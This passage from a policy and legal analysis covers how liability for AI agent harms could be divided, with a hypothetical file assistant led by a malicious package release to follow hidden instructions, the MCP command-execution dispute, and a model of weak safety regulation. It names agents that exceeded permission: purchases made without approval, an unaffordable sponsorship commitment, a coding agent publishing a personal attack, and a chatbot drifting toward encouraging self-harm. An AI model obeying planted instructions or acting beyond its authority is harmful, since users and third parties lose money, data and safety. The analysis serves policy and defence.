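The appeal judgment is narrower than lawyers feared. New Law Journal (2023) reported their concern after the appeal that a win for Tulip would make anyone who had ever contributed open-source code owe duties to all its users. But most contributors cannot put their own changes into a release, so they lack the control on which Birss relied. The volunteer was also not looking after anyone's property, and users of an ordinary package have choices that owners of bitcoin lacked. The harness builder could have kept an old version of the document reader, fixed its own copy or switched to another package.

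Part of the reasoning applies here, because only the volunteer can publish a new release under the package's name, and many programs install whatever appears there. This could support a duty not to abuse that power, and perhaps to guard the password. It does not support a duty to keep fixing bugs for years, because users can make the fixes themselves. Even for bitcoin, Birss spoke of duties that developers owe "while acting as developers", which suggests that a developer is free to quit.

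The judgment's reasoning did not depend on whether the developers were paid, so working for free would not be a defence. Birss also contrasted the bitcoin developers with a bank's programmers, who answer to a board of directors. On that view, someone who runs a project alone could be more exposed to liability than an employee who does the same work under a manager.

Even a weak claim is expensive to fight. *The tulip trading case* (McKenzie and Descours-Karmitz, 2023) reports that a legal defence fund backed by Jack Dorsey, the former head of Twitter, paid to defend eleven of the developers. Few maintainers of a PDF reader could count on such help, and legal fees could ruin someone with 10,000 euros even if the claim failed.

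### One precaution, thousands of users

A small effort by a maintainer can protect many people. Suppose two-factor login takes the volunteer an hour a year, worth 50 euros, and a stolen account would cause a loss of 1,000,000 euros. Under the Hand formula, leaving it off is careless if turning it on would lower the yearly chance of theft by more than 0.005 percentage points, or one in 20,000. If 10,000 companies install the package and each spends 2,000 euros a year on checking updates, the checks cost 20 million euros a year. The checks would still be worthwhile because they catch other problems too, but it would be unreasonable to rely on them alone when one login setting could stop the most obvious attack.

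This is a good argument for making sure somebody turns the setting on, but a much weaker one for making the volunteer pay when nobody does. The threat of liability makes a company more careful because the company still wants to sell its product. A volunteer earns nothing from the next release and can avoid the risk by not publishing it.

Suppose a successful claim would cost the volunteer 10,000 euros in savings, and two-factor login cuts the yearly chance of such a claim from 1% to 0.1%. The expected loss falls from 100 euros a year to 10. The volunteer could give up the package without losing income and avoid the risk from all future releases. They would continue only if the work was enjoyable or useful enough to outweigh the remaining risk, the fear of a lawsuit and the cost of a lawyer.

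Users are often worse off when a maintainer leaves, because they keep running a package that nobody fixes or a stranger takes it over. In the attack on the compression tool xz Utils, discovered in 2024, someone spent about two years helping an overstretched maintainer, gained the right to publish releases, and then hid a back door in one.

It is uncertain how many maintainers would leave. No BS Bitcoin's *Craig Wright Discontinues Tulip Trading Case in Major Win for Bitcoin Developers* quotes the Bitcoin Legal Defense Fund as saying that developers who feel threatened by such lawsuits choose to stop contributing, but the fund was on the developers' side. In Lawson's survey, 58% of the non-commercial developers said they would carry on as usual despite the widespread confusion about the Cyber Resilience Act. But that Act does not make anyone pay damages, and people might react very differently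 to a law that put their savings at risk.

Liability for deliberately publishing malware gives honest maintainers no reason to quit, because they can avoid it without effort. The fear of driving people away therefore does not justify protecting a maintainer who does it. Falk and Birss both thought developers might owe some duty not to sabotage their own users. The difficult cases involve ordinary carelessness, and there are better ways to reduce it than suing volunteers.

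### Other ways to protect users

#### Login rules at the registry

A registry can refuse to publish releases from anyone who has not turned on two-factor login, as PyPI already does. The rule works even if the maintainer has no idea who uses the package. A maintainer who dislikes the rule can stop publishing and owes nobody anything. The LiteLLM attack shows that the rule is not enough on its own, but it would have protected the document reader.

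Registries should be slower to demand more than this. In Lawson's analysis of 12,863 important open-source projects, the average score was 1% for signing releases and 6% for fixing the versions of dependencies. A registry that required both now would shut out most of its publishers. It could instead build signing into its upload tools, so that maintainers wouldn't have to learn how signing works.

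#### Paying the maintainer

Help Net Security reports that paid maintainers spend more time on security than unpaid ones. This may be partly because companies choose to pay for projects that are already well run. Still, payment makes it reasonable to ask for more. A maintainer with a contract can promise to answer questions or fix serious flaws within a week, and the customer can hold them to it.

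Companies already spend a good deal of money to avoid depending on maintainers. Some keep a private fork, their own modified copy of a package. Lawson cites a 2025 survey of 236 respondents in which the average organisation kept 86 private forks and spent 60 hours on each per release cycle. At 50 dollars an hour, that comes to 258,000 dollars per release cycle (86 × 60 × 50). Organisations with fewer than 250 employees kept only seven forks and spent 21 hours on each, or 1,050 dollars per fork at the same rate.

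If 200 small companies each kept a fork of the same document reader, together they would spend $210,000 per release cycle. That would pay for 4,200 hours of work on the original package, or about two full-time maintainers for a year. The Linux Foundation has an interest in making forks look expensive because it wants companies to contribute to shared projects, but even half that amount would pay for roughly one full-time maintainer on a package that has only a volunteer. This money is hard to raise because each company would rather let the others pay.

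#### Users' own copies

A company can protect itself from a malicious release by keeping an unmodified copy of a version it has checked. This does not require a fork or anything from the maintainer. But somebody then has to watch for security fixes, and many small companies have nobody to do that.

#### Public funds and foundations

Governments can avoid the problem of companies waiting for one another, because taxpayers share the cost. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, for example, pays for work on widely used open-source components. But only 1% of maintainers in the 2024 survey reported receiving money from any public body. Public programmes also have to choose which packages matter, and a document reader may look unimportant until an AI agent depends on it.

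A foundation can take over some of the administration, keep a project going when its maintainer leaves and, as a steward under the Cyber Resilience Act, deal with the authorities. But foundations are short of resources too. Of the 28 stewards in Lawson's survey, half named financial support among the things their projects most needed and 39% named legal support, though such a small sample gives only a rough indication. Lawson also found that projects with contributors from more organisations tended to have better security scores (a correlation of 0.57). Wider support might improve security, or companies might prefer to join projects that are already secure.

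#### Help from AI companies

AI companies depend on thousands of free packages, and their tools account for some of the new security reports. The Linux Foundation's *Articles about CRA* includes an April 2026 announcement that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, would give maintainers access to advanced AI. This could save maintainers a lot of work if the AI tests its own findings and drafts the fixes. If it only finds more flaws, a volunteer with one free evening a week will fall further behind. Access to a model also cannot replace money for the people who have to review the results.

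#### What would have worked for the document reader

| Measure | Would it have stopped the attack on the document reader? | Who bears the cost? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry requires two-factor login | Yes | Registry, and a few minutes for each maintainer | Attackers can steal publishing credentials instead |
| Companies pay the maintainer | Only if the contract required safer publishing | Companies that use the package | Each company waits for others to pay |
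| Public funding | Only if the grant required safer publishing | Taxpayers | Reaches few projects |
| Foundation takes over the project | Probably, if it controlled who could publish | Foundation and its donors | Foundations need money and legal help themselves |
| Harness builder keeps a checked copy | Yes, if it checked or delayed the new release | Harness builder | Security fixes arrive late |
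| AI tools for maintainers | Probably not: the attacker used a stolen password, not a flaw in the code | AI company, plus the maintainer's time | Somebody still has to review the results |

The harness builder could have combined several of these measures without waiting for a new law. It could have paid the volunteer 5,000 euros a year for 100 hours of work, on condition that the volunteer turned on two-factor login and warned the builder before each release. The volunteer could have refused, in which case the builder would have known that it had to check every release itself.

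## Judging proposals for a different division

Many lawyers and economists want the law to divide responsibility for AI agents differently. They mostly rely on four tests of who should bear a loss: who could have prevented it most cheaply, who knew or could have known of the danger, who profits from the activity, and who can pay. In the file assistant case, each test leads to a different answer.

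### Four tests, four answers

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, to give that party a reason to prevent it. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, uses this test to argue for more liability for AI developers, because they control a system's design, training data and safety measures, while users control little and usually lack the technical knowledge. But "developers" can mean both model makers and harness builders, whose precautions may differ greatly in cost.

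The cheapest precaution in the file assistant case was the volunteer's two-factor login, at 50 euros' worth of time a year. But the volunteer didn't know who used the package or how much they could lose. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test to pick out the party best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of preventing them, and to act on the result. In this case that party was the harness builder, because it knew its product could delete files and it could have delayed new releases at almost no cost.

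The knowledge test favours holding the deployer responsible, because only the deployer had been warned about the malicious release. The model maker should have known that models sometimes obey hidden instructions, but it knew nothing about this package. A test based only on actual knowledge would also reward a company for not checking for risks.

Under the profit test, whoever gains from a risky activity should bear its losses, which then become part of the product's price. This clearly excludes the volunteer but does little to distinguish among the three companies, since all of them earn money from the assistant.

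A party's ability to pay affects prevention as well as compensation. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) showed that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to be careful. In the earlier example, package checks cost the harness builder 2,000 euros a year and prevent an expected loss of 10,000 euros. But the builder has only 150,000 euros to lose, so at a 1% yearly risk its own expected loss is 1,500 euros, and it saves money by skipping the checks.

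This is an argument for making such a builder buy insurance or follow safety rules. It can also justify holding a richer company liable, if that company can make the builder more careful. The model maker could refuse to serve builders that install unchecked updates, but it would have to inspect thousands of builders.

### The dispute over the Model Context Protocol

The tests also conflict in a real dispute about the Model Context Protocol, the common format for connecting agents to tools. A harness can use the protocol to start a tool on the same computer by running a command from its settings. The official software libraries do not check whether the command starts a genuine tool, so an outsider who changes the settings may be able to run other commands.

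In April 2026 OX Security, a company that sells protection against such problems, called this a critical flaw that every product built on the libraries inherits. Its report *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* says that the company's researchers ran commands on six live platforms and found more than ten serious vulnerabilities in LiteLLM and other products that use the protocol. They also submitted a harmless test tool to 11 online directories, and nine accepted it.

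OX's estimates of exposure, 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations, warrant caution. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that the researchers extrapolated the installation figure from about 7,000 servers they found on the public internet. The download figure seems to combine several packages. The security blog post *Ox Security Report*, from flyingpenguin, gives 73 million for the official Python library, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, which add up to 152 million. Installing one package often downloads others that it needs, so the total probably counts some installations twice.

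OX proposed four changes, which flyingpenguin lists:

- run only tools that a developer has defined in advance;
- block high-risk commands by default;
- make developers switch on a clearly labelled "dangerous mode" before a program can build commands from changing inputs;
- require directories to accept only tools with a security declaration signed by a verified developer.

Anthropic, which created the protocol, declined to change the design but updated its security guidance to advise caution with local connections. According to VentureBeat, its only word on the record was "expected". By OX's account of the exchange, Anthropic said that the design is a secure default and that developers must check their inputs. TechTalks' *Anthropic’s MCP vulnerability* reports that Microsoft and LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, also called the behaviour expected, and that LangChain holds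 application authors responsible for checking inputs.

VentureBeat also sets out the technical case for the design. A local connection exists to start programs, and anyone who can edit the settings is supposed to have permission to do that. A restriction would either break the connection or move the danger into the program it starts.

OX replies that many developers will get the checks wrong. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*, OX argues that relying on developers is dangerous given their record on security.

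#### Is it riskier than installing a package?

In *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*, Hirschberg (2026), a co-founder of another security company, argues that the design is no riskier than installing a package. Hirschberg points out that many ordinary programming tools also run commands from files. Some do so without asking, whereas Claude Desktop and Cursor ask the user to approve each new connection. Hirschberg accepts that OX found real bugs but attributes them to particular products failing to keep untrusted input away from their settings.

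This is a good answer to the claim that the protocol is uniquely dangerous, but a weaker defence of the default, because a common practice can still be careless, as the tugboat owners without radios found. Hirschberg adds that the designers of these older tools assumed a person would review a file before a program acted on it, but an agent that reads a hidden instruction can now edit the file itself. Hirschberg concludes that all such tools need stronger safeguards, which would include the protocol even if Anthropic is not solely to blame.

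#### One fix or 200,000

Suppose OX's estimate of 200,000 installations is right, and each has one user, who needs an hour to secure it. At 60 euros an hour, securing them all would cost 12 million euros. If 10% of users did nothing, the others would spend 10.8 million euros and 20,000 installations would remain exposed. If changing the official libraries took 2,000 hours at the same rate, it would cost 120,000 euros, or 1% of the 12 million.

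An upstream change has drawbacks that this comparison leaves out. Users would still have to install the new version, so it would not protect everyone instantly, contrary to what OX says. Careful users often stay on an old version that they have checked. If 10% never updated, the same 20,000 installations would remain exposed. A change could also break legitimate set-ups. If half the users had to spend two hours each on repairs, that would cost another 12 million euros.

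The upstream change still has a clear advantage for users who neglect the problem. Under the present design, they may have an unsafe tool that appears to work normally. With a safer default, those who update but do nothing else would at worst have a tool that doesn't start, which they would notice. OX's Moshe Siman Tov Bustan told TechTalks that the protocol could block arbitrary commands unless a developer deliberately allowed them. This would keep the flexibility Anthropic wants while making the risk visible.

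An opt-in setting also looks better than a list of approved commands. The agent-building tool Flowise already had such a list, and OX bypassed it. flyingpenguin treats the bypass as proof that developers cannot solve the problem themselves, but the bypass also suggests that the same kind of list could fail in the official libraries.

The cheapest-preventer test therefore supports changing the libraries, but that doesn't mean Anthropic should pay for every loss. Only an application's developer knows whether strangers can reach its settings, and TechTalks reports that OX found more than 915 publicly accessible installations of LangFlow, which exposed its connection settings without requiring a login. An operator who leaves those settings open to the internet should bear a large share of the loss, even if a safer default would have prevented it. The profit test is not much help, because the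 protocol is free and Anthropic benefits from it only indirectly.

The protocol's July 2026 revision gave developers more security work in other areas. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the revision moved enforcement from the protocol to the developers who use it. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports a similar view from the internet company Akamai, which adds that the revision removed some older risks and made a stronger login standard compulsory.

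### How weak rules downstream can lower safety

If the law requires downstream companies to make a product safe, the companies upstream may do less. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with a mathematical model of two companies. One makes a general-purpose AI model, and the other adapts it for a particular use. The companies act in a fixed order:

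1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level for one or both companies.
2. The companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The model maker chooses how much safety to build in.
4. The downstream company adds more safety, or withdraws, in which case neither earns anything.

Laufer and colleagues assume that each company maximises its own profit and always obeys the rules. In the simplest version of their model, safety is a single number that the downstream company can raise but not lower. Revenue rises in proportion to the final safety level, and each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

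For example, suppose revenue equals the final safety level and the two companies split it equally. If the model maker builds in safety *a* and the downstream company raises it to *b*, the model maker's profit is *b*/2 − *a*² and the downstream company's is *b*/2 − (*b* − *a*)². Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue, so the final level is 0.5.

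Now the regulator requires the downstream company to reach 0.49, which seems harmless because the product is already safer than that. But the rule changes what the model maker can get away with:

1. Without the rule, if the model maker built in no safety, the downstream company would still add only 0.25. The model maker would lose revenue, so it had a reason to invest.
2. With the rule, the downstream company must reach 0.49 whatever the model maker does.
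3. The model maker therefore builds in nothing. It saves its whole safety cost and loses only half of the 0.01 fall in revenue.
4. The downstream company does all the work. It still makes a tiny profit, so it stays in the market.
5. Final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

The table compares this with stricter rules in the same example.

| Minimum safety level | Model maker adds | Final safety | Model maker's profit | Downstream company's profit |
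|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49, downstream only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1, downstream only | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the model maker, 1 downstream | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In this example, any downstream minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, by up to a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum reduces safety under any revenue split that gives both companies a share. A minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot reduce safety. A strict rule for the downstream company alone doubles safety in this example, but the model maker takes all the profit.

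When the rules cover both companies, both earn more than they would without regulation. A promise alone would not achieve this, because once the model maker had invested, the downstream company would gain by stopping at 0.75. Regulation prevents that, which may help explain why some companies ask for it.

Laufer and colleagues' model is an argument about incentives, and they did not test it on real companies. Its most doubtful assumption for agents is that upstream and downstream safety work are interchangeable. An approval prompt in the harness can partly make up for an AI model that obeys hidden instructions, but it cannot stop the AI model from giving false answers. Laufer and colleagues also leave out lawsuits, so their analysis does not show that making deployers liable would reduce safety. It does suggest that a regulator setting a rule only for downstream companies should check that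 the rule demands more than those companies already achieve.

### Six proposals

#### Strict liability for model makers

Representative Trahan's draft bill takes roughly this approach. It would spare victims the difficult task of proving that the model maker trained its model carelessly, and the model maker can usually pay the damages. The model maker would also have to consider whether releasing a model was worth the risk at all, a question that negligence cases seldom reach.

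Strict liability would also make the model maker pay for other companies' choices. If the model maker bore the whole loss in the file assistant case, the harness builder could save 2,000 euros a year by skipping its checks and lose nothing after an attack. Recourse against the builder would restore some of its incentive to run the checks, but only up to 150,000 euros. Strict liability is easier to justify for harms that mainly the model maker could have reduced, such as a model breaking into a server without being instructed to.

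Haykel suggests a milder change, in which courts would presume the developer liable if an agent departed from published reliability methods or industry best practice and the departure caused an injury. The developer could rebut this presumption by proving that it had met the applicable standards or, if there were none, had maintained reasonable safeguards. The presumption would help victims who lack access to the developer's records, but they would still need to show which company's work fell short.

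#### Liability for whoever runs the agent

A victim can usually identify the company that runs an agent, and that company chose the agent, sets its permissions and holds its logs. Haykel describes how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a bereaved customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a discount after travelling. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for the information on its website, including what its chatbot said. Moffatt did not have to find out whether the model or the surrounding software had caused the mistake.

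This approach works badly when the person running the agent is a consumer. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He could not pay that, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. A rule that made every user answer for such commitments would put the loss on the person least able to prevent it.

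Businesses that run agents may also be unable to recover the cost from the supplier at fault. The deployer in the file assistant case could recover only 90,000 euros under its suppliers' liability caps. A good version of this rule would therefore apply only to businesses and would restrict such caps.

#### Duties scaled to control and capability

Regulators could instead give each company duties that match what it controls, with stricter duties for agents that can do more damage. The harness builder would have to check packages and require approval for deletions, the model maker to test the model's resistance to hidden instructions, and the deployer to investigate warnings. This would avoid the gap in Laufer and colleagues' example, because the rules would cover both ends of the value chain.

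Control is hard to measure, however, and companies can give it up. A harness builder might leave out a remote off switch so that it has no duty to use one. The law could also count control that a company could reasonably have kept, but companies would disagree about what was reasonable, much as OX and Anthropic disagree about who should check commands. Scaled duties also do not settle who compensates the victim when a company breaks them.

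#### Immunity in return for audits

Haykel discusses two bills from 2025 that offered developers protection from lawsuits in return for safety work. Under California's SB 813, private organisations licensed by the state's attorney general would audit and certify developers, and certified developers would have a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. The federal RISE Act would protect developers from claims over errors that occur when doctors, lawyers or other licensed professionals use the developers' AI systems. In return, developers would have to publish details such as training data and known failures. The professionals would remain responsible for their own decisions.

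Such immunity could make companies more open. At present, internal research into a model's dangers can help a claimant prove that the company knew about them, as in *Garcia*. A company with immunity could publish that research, and other companies could use it to prevent accidents.

But the auditors would depend on developers for business, so they might compete by being lenient. Haykel also warns that an audit could become outdated within weeks, that the attorney general might lack the expertise to notice, and that the riskiest developers might not take part. Even a capable company's own checks can fail. OpenAI designed its Operator agent to ask before making purchases, but the agent spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission. Complete immunity is a lot to give developers in return for an audit that may miss the next failure. Regulators could require the audit without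 offering immunity, and courts could treat a good result as evidence of reasonable care.

#### No-fault compensation funds

A fund could pay victims quickly without deciding who was at fault. This would suit the 400 consumers, whose individual losses are too small to justify a lawsuit. It would also help people harmed by an agent when every company had taken reasonable care.

The companies' incentives would depend on how the fund charged them. Suppose 1,000 harness builders each have a 1% yearly chance of causing a 1,000,000-euro loss. The fund would pay an average of 10 million euros a year, or 10,000 per builder, before administrative costs. If every builder paid the same amount, one that spent 2,000 euros on checks would still owe 10,000 and gain almost nothing from them. If the checks stopped 70% of attacks and the fund cut that builder's contribution to 3,000 euros, the builder would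 spend 5,000 in total and save 5,000.

Setting fair discounts would require safety evidence that few companies now publish. The fund would also need large reserves or government backing, because one malicious package could harm many builders' customers in the same week.

#### Allocation by the interaction between user and system

Yao proposes that courts study how the user and the agent worked together, and distinguishes three types of interaction:

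- **Pure tool use.** The user controls each step, so the ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply.
- **Collaborative planning.** Either the user sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, or the agent gives advice and the user acts on it. In the first case, Yao compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. In the second, the user resembles a professional who relies on a consultant and must question bad advice.
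- **Autonomous drift.** The agent abandons the user's goal for another. Yao compares this to an employee who leaves work to pursue private business, for which the employer is not liable. The developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

A court would classify the harmful step rather than the whole incident. It would ask whether the log shows a human goal, whether a chain of smaller goals or tool requests connects that goal to the harmful step, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent took a high-risk action without confirmation.

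In the Davos case, the sponsorship was a means to Heyneman's goal, so Yao calls it collaborative planning. The companies behind the agent could be liable for failing to require confirmation or limit spending, while Heyneman's share of the liability would grow if he had knowingly given the agent authority to pay. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed court papers citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Yao would place most of the blame on the lawyers if the program had clearly warned them to check, and more on the developer if the program had presented the citations as verified.

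Yao's third case follows the allegations in *Garcia*. A companion chatbot that moves towards encouraging self-harm without being asked to has drifted, so its developer would be liable. In the fourth case, a coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. The agent's operator had allowed it to write blog posts but reportedly did not review this one. Yao treats this as a mixture of planning and drift. The operator's liability would depend on how much freedom they had knowingly given the agent, and the developer could be liable for letting it publish such claims without review.

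Yao would also set a standard of care, the "Reasonable Agent". An agent should get confirmation before high-risk actions, show its sources and uncertainty, regularly check that it is still working toward the user's goal, and keep logs that reveal tampering. If logs were missing, the court could draw conclusions against the company that controlled them. It is much easier for a judge to check for these features than to decide whether a company trained its model well enough.

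The framework is better at separating users from companies than at dividing a loss among companies. Yao often refers to "the developer", or to the developer or deployer, without saying how a model maker and a harness builder should share the blame. The comparison with human workers is also incomplete. When an employer is not liable for an employee's private business, the victim can still sue the employee. Nobody can collect money from an AI agent, so the proposal needs its separate rule making the developer pay.

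Assigning users even a small share of fault can defeat their claims in some places. Haykel explains that four US states and the District of Columbia bar a claim if the victim was even 1% at fault. Another 33 states bar it once the victim's share reaches 50% or 51%. In those places, a court that treated an unclear prompt as part of a shared plan could leave the user without any compensation.

### What each proposal would change for the file assistant

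The table uses the same shares of fault as before. Under the present division, with joint liability, the model maker pays 212,500 euros, the harness builder 150,000 and the deployer 637,500. None of the proposals requires the volunteer to pay.

| Proposal | Who compensates the victims | Final cost in euros | Effect on prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for model makers | Model maker, for the full 1,000,000 | Model maker bears 1,000,000 without recourse, or 212,500 if the present division applies afterwards | Better resistance to hidden instructions; without recourse, little reason for the builder to check packages |
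| Liability for whoever runs the agent | Deployer, for the full 1,000,000 | Deployer bears 910,000 if its suppliers' caps apply | Deployer investigates warnings and chooses suppliers more carefully |
| Duties scaled to control and capability | No change | No change if the loss still occurs | Builder delays new releases and requires approval for deletions, which would probably have prevented most of the loss |
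| Immunity in return for audits | Builder and deployer, if the model maker is certified | Model maker 0, builder 150,000, deployer 850,000 | Depends on whether the audit tests for hidden instructions |
| No-fault compensation fund | Fund, for up to 1,000,000 if it covers businesses | Spread across all contributing companies | Weak unless safer companies pay less |
| Allocation by interaction | The companies; users are not at fault, because nothing connects their requests to sending files to a stranger | No change, unless the court treats one company as "the developer" | Harness asks before it sends or deletes files, and keeps better logs |
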